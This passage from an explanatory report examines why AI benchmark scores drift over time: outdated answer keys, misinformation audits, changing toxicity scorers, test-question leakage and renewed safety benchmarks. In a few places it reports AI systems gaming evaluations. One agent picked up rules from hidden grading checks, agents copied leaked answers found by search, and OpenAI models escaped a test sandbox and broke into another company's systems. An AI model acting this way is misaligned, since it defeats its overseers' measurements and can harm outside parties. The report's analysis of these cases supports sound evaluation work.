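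The same arithmetic suggests that two of the published drift scores are wrong. A model can get an undeserved mark or penalty only where the answer key differs from the current fact, so the two rates together can't exceed the drift score. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini's two rates add up to 35%, above the published 24.2%. BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so its two rates should add up to exactly the drift score, but they total between 26% and 30% for every model, less than half of the published 63.8%. Both published scores match, to two decimal places, the share of questions that another model in the study, Qwen2.5-14B, answered correctly by current facts, so the most likely explanation is a copying error. With corrected figures, BoolQ no longer stands out, and between a quarter and two-fifths of the time-sensitive answers on most of the benchmarks had gone out of date.

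These figures also depend on how well the software found current facts. Human reviewers judged 89.5% of a sample of 105 retrieved answers to be accurate. A wrong answer from the web can make a valid key look outdated. An outdated key could also look valid, because the language model was instructed to accept evidence that was not the most recent, so some of the "current" facts may have been old.

The effect on a benchmark's overall score is much smaller. GPT-4o-mini's 13-point gap on Natural Questions applies to only a tenth of the questions, so an up-to-date answer key would raise its total by about 1.3 points. The largest change for any model on any of the five benchmarks is about 3 points, for GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A change of that size could reverse the order of two closely matched models, but it would not turn a poor score into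 a good one.

Jiang and colleagues first tested the models without the passage that comes with each BoolQ question. When they included it, GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap fell from +4.4 to −14.9 points, and six of the other seven models also moved toward the old answers. They conclude that outdated passages mislead models, but BoolQ is a reading test that requires answering from the passage. The result does show that a model may set aside newer knowledge in favour of an older text in front of it, which matters for chatbots that read web pages.

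### Repeated audits of false news claims

Testers can avoid an outdated answer key by writing new questions for each test. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, does this when it audits leading chatbots. Each audit tests every chatbot on ten false claims from recent news, presented in three ways (Dataconomy, *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses*, 2025). The audits were monthly in 2025 and are now quarterly.

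The table's June 2025 figures come from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025), the July figures from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and the rest from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Except for July, the last column is the remainder after the other two.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
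| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

In January 2026, the share of false claims repeated was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

The share of false claims that chatbots repeated nearly doubled, from 18% to 35%, which made headlines, but the share they debunked also rose, from 51% to 65%. Both could rise because the chatbots stopped declining to answer. Among actual answers, the share repeating the falsehood rose less, from 26% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got worse depends on how bad a refusal is. The July 2025 audit counted non-answers as failures, and by that measure the failure rate fell from 49% to 35% over the year.

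The rate also rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as in the whole year. All the chatbots receive the same ten claims, so one or two unusually convincing falsehoods can change the average considerably. Each chatbot's result is based on only about 30 answers. Mistral's rate was 37% in both years. Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI.

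These audits do not measure how an unchanged model's results shift over time. Between the two August audits, the claims changed, companies replaced their models, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that companies also made chatbots answer more questions and gave them web access. The January and May 2026 audits both tested a product called ChatGPT-5.2, but on different claims, so the claims alone could explain any difference in its results. To separate the causes, a tester would have to save a model with its settings and test it on both old and new claims.

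### What web search fixes and what it adds

A frozen model without web search can't know about events after its training. In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. A few weeks later, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all six rejected the premise (NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026)). Across 30 questions about 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran, the chatbots debunked the claim about three-quarters of the time. They also failed less often than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search as a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood.

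Search results become part of the model's input, so the same weights can give a different answer to the same question a week later. NewsGuard found that people who want to spread falsehoods place false stories on little-read websites, in social media posts and on sites full of AI-generated articles, where a chatbot may find them and treat them as news. One story from a Russian influence operation falsely claimed that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. An earlier audit, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), found that chatbots repeated stories from a network of fake local newspapers in about a third of their replies.

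NPR cites Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A false story may therefore do the most damage before fact-checkers respond. But fact-checkers' corrections don't always solve the problem. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got misinformation from several models both before and after it published articles about the false claims.

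Publishing a test can also change later results. After NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. Anyone who repeated the same 30 questions would probably see an improvement, even if the products were no better at handling other false stories.

### Voting rules in the 2026 US midterms

Election questions need a new answer key for each election, and sometimes for each day. The correct answer to "Can I still register to vote?" changes overnight when the registration deadline passes.

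For the November 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI search summaries. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions for election searches. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Mistakes in 5.9% of answers could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

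The 13.9% combines outdated answers with other errors, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from rules that changed. Some errors about voting have nothing to do with recent news. PBS reported that in early 2024, another group of testers found that four of five chatbots told users Nevada closed voter registration weeks before election day, although the state had allowed same-day registration since 2019.

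The weights and the surrounding system may also have changed during the test, and the published results don't identify model versions. In mid-October, Anthropic said it would add voting data from Democracy Works to Claude (WTKG's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026)), so October's answers may come from before and after that change. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, adds that Anthropic had recently updated Claude's default instructions on its website. Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of their work through the API, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the API and the website and found similar answers. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. If so, the one-in-four figure may already have been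 out of date when voters read it.

The timing matters because more people ask about an election as it approaches, so even a constant error rate would give more voters a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.5% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app in one week before the midterms were about elections or voting, and the company expected that share to grow.

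Other tests from the same period gave very different numbers. States United's *AI and Elections* found errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT in late 2025. In early 2026 it found no errors from either, although many answers were incomplete. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported on a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. These studies asked different questions and scored answers differently, so an apparent trend across their results may not reflect a change in the products.

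Asking the same questions frequently makes it easier to tell when an answer changed. During the 2024 presidential campaign, researchers at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected more than 16 million responses (Fortune (2025)). With answers this frequent, a tester can check whether a change followed a news event or a new model release. Some changes would still be unexplained, because a company can alter its product without announcing it.

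### Old replies and a new scoring tool

A result can change even if the questions, the model and its replies stay the same, because testers often score replies with software that can itself change. The clearest demonstration, from 2023, concerns Google's toxicity scorer, Perspective. Google doesn't always announce updates to Perspective and doesn't let users go back to an earlier version.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used the Perspective API to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models will continue them with something offensive. Perspective rated about 21,700 of the openings as toxic when the collection came out in 2020, but only about 11,700 in February 2023.

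Much of this difference seems to come from fixes to a faulty scoring tool, although standards of offence do change too. The opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" scored 0.84 out of 1 for toxicity in 2020 and 0.11 in 2023. Some openings with misspelt swear words went from low scores to high ones.

The researchers then rescored saved replies from the 37 models in HELM, a large benchmark that adds new models over time and was less than six months old. The share of toxic replies changed for only 13 models, but 24 models changed places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd when its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model dropped three places with no change in its score because others had overtaken it. The jumps were so large partly because the models' scores were close together, so a small change could move a model many places.

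Outdated scores can also make a new safety method look effective when it isn't. Pozzobon and colleagues used the latest version of Perspective to rescore the output of UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic that other researchers had published a few months earlier. UDDIA's score for worst-case toxicity (the average, over all prompts, of the most toxic of 25 replies) fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the text was the same. If a researcher had scored a new method with the latest version and compared it with UDDIA's published figure, they could have reported an improvement of about 10 points that came entirely from the change in Perspective.

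Language models used as judges change too, as OpenAI's graders did after GPT-5's system card came out. A judge that grades from its own knowledge can also be out of date. If its training data ended before India overtook China in population, it may mark "India" wrong even without an outdated answer key. Supplying a current reference answer reduces that risk. In *When Benchmarks Age*, the judge only had to decide whether two answers stated the same fact, and it agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

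For benchmarks that keep adding models, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it each time a model is added. If the scores for those texts change, the scoring tool has changed, and the testers should rescore every earlier model. The same check works for a language model used as a judge, if the testers have saved the original replies.

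## How does leakage of test questions distort results over time?

Rescoring saved replies can correct for a changed scoring tool, but not for a model that was trained on the answers. Developers collect training text from much of the public web, where researchers also publish their tests. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes test questions or answers.

Contamination makes it unfair to compare an old result with a new one. A model that finished training before a test came out can't have seen its questions, but a later model may have. If the later model scores ten points higher, some of those points may come from memory rather than ability.

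A frozen model's score can also change if the model can search the web. As copies of a test spread online, the model may find the answers while taking the test. Researchers call this search-time contamination.

### Problems from before and after a training cutoff

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, studied the first effect using GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021. They tested both models on problems from Codeforces, which runs programming contests, and Project Euler, which sets mathematical puzzles. Both sites had been publishing new problems since long before that date. Neither model solved any of the roughly 70 Project Euler problems published after the cutoff, although both solved some earlier ones. An informal check cited in the paper found a similar contrast among the easiest Codeforces problems,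 where GPT-4 solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones.

The newer problems might simply have been harder, so Roberts and colleagues looked for a clearer sign of contamination. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code. Among problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on those with more mentions, even after the researchers controlled for official difficulty. The odds of success rose by 4.5% on Codeforces and 47.8% on Project Euler for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count. Among the 1,378 Codeforces problems from after the cutoff, the count made no difference.

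If GPT-4 did better on popular problems only because they were easier, it should also have done better on popular problems published after its training cutoff. It didn't, which is good evidence that it had trained on solutions to the older problems. This evidence doesn't show how many points that training added to its score.

### How much does exposure add?

A model can train on a question and still get it wrong. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure directly, using 2,048 new database and programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers and no clue to which was correct, so a model that had not seen the answer could only guess. Singh trained two copies of each of two models, giving each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks. Comparing the two copies on the same task removed any difference in difficulty.

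Exposure to the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from about 25%. The gain was nearly as large when Singh reworded the tasks, so rewording a leaked test may not remove the distortion. But each copy of the model still got most of the tasks in its half wrong, even though its training data had included every answer to them 64 times.

Gains from leakage also vary between tests. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a small model trained on ordinary examples with one whose training also included three copies of six benchmarks. The leaked benchmarks raised the average score by 10.8 points, from 42.5% to 53.3%. They nearly doubled the score on one mathematics contest, from 21.7% to 40%, but left it at 77.5% on another. A reader therefore can't correct for contamination by subtracting a standard number of points.

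### Twenty benchmarks and four recent models

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues looked for leaked test questions in four base models (models that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions). They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Base models usually continue by making up more questions, but some of these reproduced word for word other questions from the same test that were not in the input, along with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base even copied a typo ("examble") from HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

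Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer. By this rule, 96% of HumanEval, 85% of a science test called OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked to ERNIE. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9%, 0% and 0.8%.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score.

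| Base model | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Loss | Loss without WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 | 16.0 |

ERNIE went from first place to last. The last column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out the deductions for WinoGrande, a benchmark built from pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model that sees one sentence of a pair can write the other without having trained on it. Qin and colleagues say these matches are not evidence of leakage but still deduct them. The WinoGrande deductions account for about a third of the two smallest losses.

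The losses also overstate the effect of the leaks the researchers found, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without help. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7%, but it could probably have solved many of the problems anyway, since DeepSeek's model scored 76% on them with few signs of leakage.

But the strict matching rule misses some leaks. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions with different reference solutions, so only 6% of it counts as leaked for ERNIE under this rule. If only the question has to match, the figure is 99%, and the average losses for the four models range from about 3.5 to 24 points. A model may also have trained on questions that it did not reproduce. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore recommend treating "no contamination detected" as a statement about the testers' method and access, not as proof that the training data is clean.

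Leakage can affect successive versions of a model differently. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests AI agents on computer tasks and grades them with checks that the agents don't see. Qin and colleagues found that Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote down rules from these hidden checks while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach and did not mention vocal ranges. When the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden check used. The counts are approximate because an automatic judge produced them from one attempt per task, but they give reason to doubt that a higher score for K3.1 Pro would reflect only better skills.

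A later model can also score higher on an old test without any leak, because it knows more. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find information on the web. With no web access and four tries per question, one model answered 44.5% of the questions. The paper notes that broad general knowledge could explain this result even if the questions had never leaked.

### Finding the answers during the test

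In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave the first account of models finding test answers through web search. They ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult expert questions. They flagged a question if the agent retrieved a page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets, and the page's address contained the benchmark's name. This happened for about 3.4% of HLE questions. In some logs, an agent used the answer it had found instead of its own calculation.

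Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, were lower than with unrestricted search, which suggests that pages published after the release had helped. The filter was imperfect because some pages lack a reliable date, and some newer pages may have contained useful information rather than leaked answers. This comparison is still the closest evidence that an agent's score rises as a test spreads online. The researchers did not give the same frozen agent the same questions at two dates, which would be needed to show the effect directly.

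Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a study from June, looked beyond Hugging Face and separated three levels of leakage:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include an address that points to a benchmark or a question bank. The agent may not have opened the page.
- **Question-context leakage:** the agent opens a page that contains the wording of the question, or the text it came from, without the answer.
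- **Explicit answer leakage:** the agent opens a page that contains both the question and its correct answer.

Software detected the first level by comparing web addresses with a list of websites and keywords. For the second, it measured the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question, as a share of the question's length. For the third, a language model checked whether the page paired the exact question with the right answer. When people reviewed 160 questions from one benchmark, they confirmed every answer leak the model had flagged and found that it had caught 83% of the real ones.

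Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches the researchers could inspect in full. The table gives its results on six medical benchmarks. The share of retrieved answers is calculated from the study's counts.

| Benchmark and year | Questions | Answer retrieved | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, no leakage detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (2020) | 1,273 | 2.7% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
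| MMLU, medical part (2021) | 544 | 7.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| MedMCQA (2022) | 2,089 | 24.3% | 87.3% | 90.2% |
| MedXpertQA (2025) | 2,450 | 0.9% | 40.6% | 37.6% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry (2025) | 149 | 2.0% | 24.8% | 20.8% |
| Medbullets (2025) | 298 | 3.0% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

The older benchmarks leaked more as a group, and the agent retrieved answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because older tests have had more time to spread. But age can't fully explain the difference, because MedQA is the oldest of the six and leaked far less than MedMCQA. MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which many revision websites reproduce.

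### Are leaked questions as hard as the others?

The effect of leakage on a score depends on how many questions leaked and how much the leaks helped. If λ is the share of questions that leaked, then

$$\text{inflation}=\lambda\times(a_{\text{with leak}}-a_{\text{without leak}}),$$

where both accuracies refer to the same leaked questions. A normal test run doesn't reveal the second accuracy, because the agent has already seen the leak. Wang and colleagues estimate it from the agent's accuracy on other questions, which assumes that the two groups are equally hard.

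Their headline result, that leakage inflated performance by up to 4%, depends on this assumption. The figure matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 HLE questions (24.8%) and on those with no detected leakage (20.8%). But the agent retrieved the answer to only three of the 149. Even if it would otherwise have got all three wrong, retrieving those answers added only two percentage points to its accuracy.

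The rest of the difference comes from questions where the search results merely included a suspicious web address. The agent answered 18 of these 66 questions correctly (27%), compared with 16 of the 77 without any detected leakage (21%). With so few questions, chance could easily explain that gap. The list of suspicious keywords includes "test" and "question", so an ordinary page about blood tests could count as leakage.

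On MedMCQA, the same subtraction gives a negative result, as if leakage had lowered the score by three points. This is implausible, because the agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions whose answers it had retrieved. Those questions were probably harder than the rest, since an agent that can't find an answer keeps searching and has more chances to come across a copy of the test. The bias can also go the other way, since the most widely copied exam questions may cover the most familiar material. The agent scored about 85% on the questions without retrieved answers. If both groups were equally hard, leakage would have inflated the overall score by roughly 2.5 points.

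Wang and colleagues also followed individual questions from one search step to the next, which avoids comparing different questions. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was correct 19% of the time just before it retrieved a leaked answer and 79% one step later. These figures exaggerate the effect because the researchers counted steps where the agent had no answer yet as wrong. However, accuracy fell after the agent had seen only a suspicious address, so progress in the search doesn't fully explain the jump.

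Han and colleagues had used a stronger check a year earlier. They reran the questions for which an agent had retrieved a Hugging Face copy, this time with that website blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, blocking the website revealed a benefit from leakage for the most thorough agent. Comparing leaked with other questions had not shown this benefit because that method assumes both groups are equally difficult. The overall inflation was small, since 15 points on 3.4% of the HLE questions adds only about half a point to the total.

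Widespread leakage can also have little effect if a model can already answer the questions correctly. Wang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. The system scored 99% with web search and 97% without it.

### Leaked safety tests

Leakage can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. If the requests in a refusal test end up in a model's safety training, paired with refusals, the model may learn to refuse those requests while still complying with similar ones, so the test overstates its safety. If a model has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge, for example in biology, the test makes it look more capable than it is, and its developer may restrict it unnecessarily.

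For refusal tests, the evidence is mainly warnings and checks for overlap. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which introduced one such test, leaves open whether contamination will become as serious a problem for safety benchmarks as for ability benchmarks, and suggests adding a private set of questions. *Gate AI* (2026) says that detectors built on language models have almost certainly trained on public examples of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model), but does not measure the effect. *HARC* (2026) reports that one of its training datasets shared topics with its attack tests but no exact prompts. None of these papers measures how much leakage changes a refusal rate. Researchers could measure this with Singh's design by training two copies of a model to refuse different halves of a test and comparing them on the same requests.

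The case is stronger for dangerous-knowledge tests, although the evidence comes from ordinary ability tests. Many dangerous-knowledge tests also ask factual questions with one correct answer, and leakage clearly raises scores on such questions. The nearest example is GPQA, which includes graduate-level biology and chemistry. ERNIE reproduced 35% of its questions, and marking those wrong lowers the score from 59% to 33%. But GPQA does not measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon, so this result shows only that a similar test would be vulnerable.

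Web search makes the results of dangerous-knowledge tests harder to interpret. If a chatbot can find and explain a dangerous method online, that ability is part of the risk it poses, and a tester should not dismiss it as contamination. But if the chatbot finds the test's answer key, it has shown only that it can copy an answer. The tester has to read the search log to tell which happened.

### Canary strings, private tests and isolation

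A canary string is a unique series of characters that the makers of a test put in its files so that developers can find the files in their training data and remove them. This works only if every copy keeps the string and every developer looks for it. Roberts and colleagues report that canary strings failed to keep BIG-bench, a large public benchmark, out of GPT-4's training data. Han and colleagues found that other people had removed the strings from some copies of HLE and GPQA. Both benchmarks also require users to request access on Hugging Face, but some users had uploaded copies without this restriction.

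Keeping a test private keeps its questions out of training data unless someone leaks them. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that this closes only one of five routes to contamination. A model may still have trained on the questions' source documents, on later reports that reveal the answers, or on many questions that follow the same pattern. It may also find the answers during the test. For example, keeping a test private offers little protection if its questions are based on published medical case reports that are in the training data.

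Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that private tests also make results harder for outsiders to check. They propose publishing each question as the internal numbers that a model computes while reading it, instead of as text. A model could answer from these numbers, but developers could not easily train on them. Since every model computes different numbers, testers would need a reliable way to translate them between models.

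Testing a model without access to the open web prevents it from looking up the answers there. But the answers may already be inside the test environment, for instance if a software project's saved history contains the fix the model is supposed to write. A capable model may also break out of the environment. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether this gave the models an answer key. OpenAI said in its first disclosure that it had, while independent investigators found that the attack was aimed at the scoring system. The incident shows that isolation can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because OpenAI had relaxed its safety settings for the test.

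Isolation also changes what the test measures. If the deployed system can search the web, a test without search leaves out part of what users get. Wang and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same closed collection of documents to search, which would make results easier to compare over time. But the collection would slowly become less like the web that the deployed system uses.

The makers of a test can't guarantee that an agent won't find the answers online, because that depends on the agent, its search tool and the date. Testers have to check each run and report what they find, but Angulo and colleagues found that few do. Of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, only 5% fully reported their controls against direct leakage into training data, and none covered all five leakage routes. If a frozen model scores higher on the same test a year later, a tester needs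 the original search settings and a list of the pages the model opened to find out whether leaked answers caused the rise.

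## Do benchmarks that are renewed over time solve the problem?

Test makers can limit leakage by replacing questions before copies spread online. New questions can also cover recent events, laws and attacks that the old ones missed. Researchers often call benchmarks renewed this way "live" or "dynamic".

Benchmarks can stop being useful quickly. Ulurmak and Kurban summarise an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. Saturation affected 54.5% of the benchmarks that were more than five years old, but also 42.9% of those less than two years old. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium with its own safety benchmark, cites an assessment called BenchRisk in which 26 AI benchmarks had a median longevity score of 5 out of 100.

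### Five ways to renew a test

The simplest way to renew a benchmark is to keep the old questions, add new ones and date each one. *LiveMathematicianBench* takes multiple-choice questions from recent mathematics papers and reports accuracy by month. A reader can then compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training ended.

In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) described a test of ability rather than safety, with 1,000 questions in six areas, including mathematics, coding and data analysis. They planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so the whole test would change in about six months. They also planned to keep the newest questions private for a month.

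The first two updates fell short of this plan. The first added 90 questions without replacing any, and the second replaced 132 of the 1,000. Updates were also probably less than monthly, because White and colleagues had completed only these two when they wrote, and their results include models from November 2024, five months after the launch. The benchmark still kept changing, and the version that *Position* (2026) analysed had 21 tasks in seven areas, up from 18 in six.

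A test can also draw its questions from the news. *SafetyQuizzer* (Shi, Jing and colleagues, 2025) looks up recent events and combines them with jailbreak templates to write subtly offensive questions in Chinese. Models declined these questions less often than those in other benchmarks, but the attacks succeeded about equally often. The extra answers must therefore have been mostly harmless, so the lower refusal rate alone would have made the models look less safe than they were. SafetyQuizzer's questions stay current only if someone keeps running its public code.

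In Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, people write inputs that a current model gets wrong, developers train a new model on those inputs, and people then try to fool the new one. If nobody organises another round, the collected inputs become a static benchmark, which is how Di Bonaventura and colleagues used Dynabench's hate speech sentences. The inputs also tend to be hardest for the models that people were trying to fool, so comparing those models with others on the same inputs can be unfair.

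AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, has 12,000 public prompts per language for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test (MLCommons, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*). Both sets come from a single pool, and MLCommons designed them to be statistically equivalent. So if a model does much better on the practice prompts, its developer has probably trained it on them.

MLCommons says it intends to update the prompts regularly. In February 2025, version 1.1 added French, and MLCommons (2025) described it as the first of several updates that year. Adding a language makes the test relevant to more users, but it doesn't renew the English prompts. Keeping prompts secret doesn't keep them current either, because the slang in a hidden prompt goes out of date just as it does in a public one.

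Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine several of these methods in *LiveSecBench*, a Chinese safety benchmark. They base questions on public incidents and user feedback, use software to write variations, keep the questions private, and drop a question once most mainstream models pass it reliably. Their second release, in December 2025, compared 57 models on 852 questions. They planned the next for March 2026, with new tests for image generation and AI agents.

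LiveSecBench scores models with Elo ratings, a system from chess. A judge compares two models' answers, and the winner takes rating points from the loser. If R_A and R_B are the two ratings, the expected chance that model A wins is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

Only the differences between models' Elo ratings matter. If every model became safer by the same amount, all the ratings could stay the same. An unchanged model's rating can also fall because safer models have joined the comparison. Elo ratings can therefore show which of two models did better on a given release of the benchmark, but not whether either still meets a fixed standard.

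### How AIR-BENCH Live updates itself

The most fully described renewal of a safety benchmark is *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, July 2026). Its predecessor, AIR-BENCH 2024, used only English prompts to test whether models refuse harmful requests in 314 risk categories drawn from government and company policies. *AIR-BENCH Live* describes software that updates both the categories and the prompts.

The software first searches 16 sources of law and policy, including the websites of the US Congress, the EU AI Office and China's internet regulator. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, extracts clauses that might describe a risk and translates them into English if needed. Further checks remove clauses about matters such as committees and budgets, and keep those that describe a specific harm a tester could try to elicit, such as fraud or help with weapons. A person reviews the remaining clauses.

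Next, the software sorts each clause into a tree of risks. The tree has four levels, from four broad areas at the top to hundreds of specific risks at the bottom. A model works down from the top, choosing one branch at each level, and then either matches the clause to an existing risk or proposes a new one. Another model checks the tree for duplicates, and a person reviews the result. This process added 21 risks, for a total of 335. The new risks include the theft of a model's weights, cyberattacks by autonomous AI and the use of faked media in elections. These risks came from 31 clauses, including 17 from the United States and six from China.

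The last step is to write prompts for the new risks and rewrite those for the old ones. GPT-5.4-mini drafts eight prompts for each risk, writing as various invented people so that the wording differs naturally, and the benchmark keeps five. The model then makes a second version of each prompt by adding an opening that appeals to some authority. At each stage, a larger model criticises the draft and GPT-5.4-mini revises it. A third model translates the prompts into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

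This process keeps the test close to current law, which may be what a company's compliance team needs. It does less to keep the test current with new attacks, because laws usually change more slowly than jailbreaks do. The current version includes only one jailbreak technique, the appeal to authority.

### Fourteen models on old and new prompts

Naphade ran 14 models on the old prompts and on a sample of the new ones. GPT-5.4-mini judged both sets of responses, scoring a refusal 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. The new sample had two prompts for each risk in each language, one with the appeal to authority and one without, for a total of 670 prompts in English and 2,680 across all four languages.

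| Model | Old prompts (English) | New prompts (English) | New prompts (four languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
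| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

In English, scores fell by 0.06 on average. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.49 and Kimi K2 from 0.81 to 0.62, while Llama 3.3 70B rose by 0.03. DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 account for more than 60% of the total fall. With only 670 new English prompts, a change of 0.02 or 0.03 could be due to chance.

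The paper concludes that the new prompts are hardest for the most compliant models, those that most readily carry out harmful requests, but this depends on which score is used to sort the models. Kimi K2 had the fourth-highest score on the old prompts, so a reader of those results would not have identified it as compliant. When the two models with perfect scores are excluded, the scores of the six models that looked safer on the old prompts fell by an average of 0.09, and those of the six that looked less safe fell by an average of 0.05. The old results therefore gave little warning of which models would do badly on the new prompts.

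#### Why the fall is not a measure of ageing

The same models answered both sets, so changes in the models can't explain the fall in scores. The 0.06-point fall also doesn't show how much validity the old prompts had lost since 2024, because the new prompts differ from them in more than age. Half of the sampled prompts include an appeal to authority, which the software adds to make refusal less likely. The software also removes words such as "hypothetical" and steers the prompts toward clear harmful intent and realistic detail. Someone could have written harder prompts like these in 2024, and scores might have fallen just as much.

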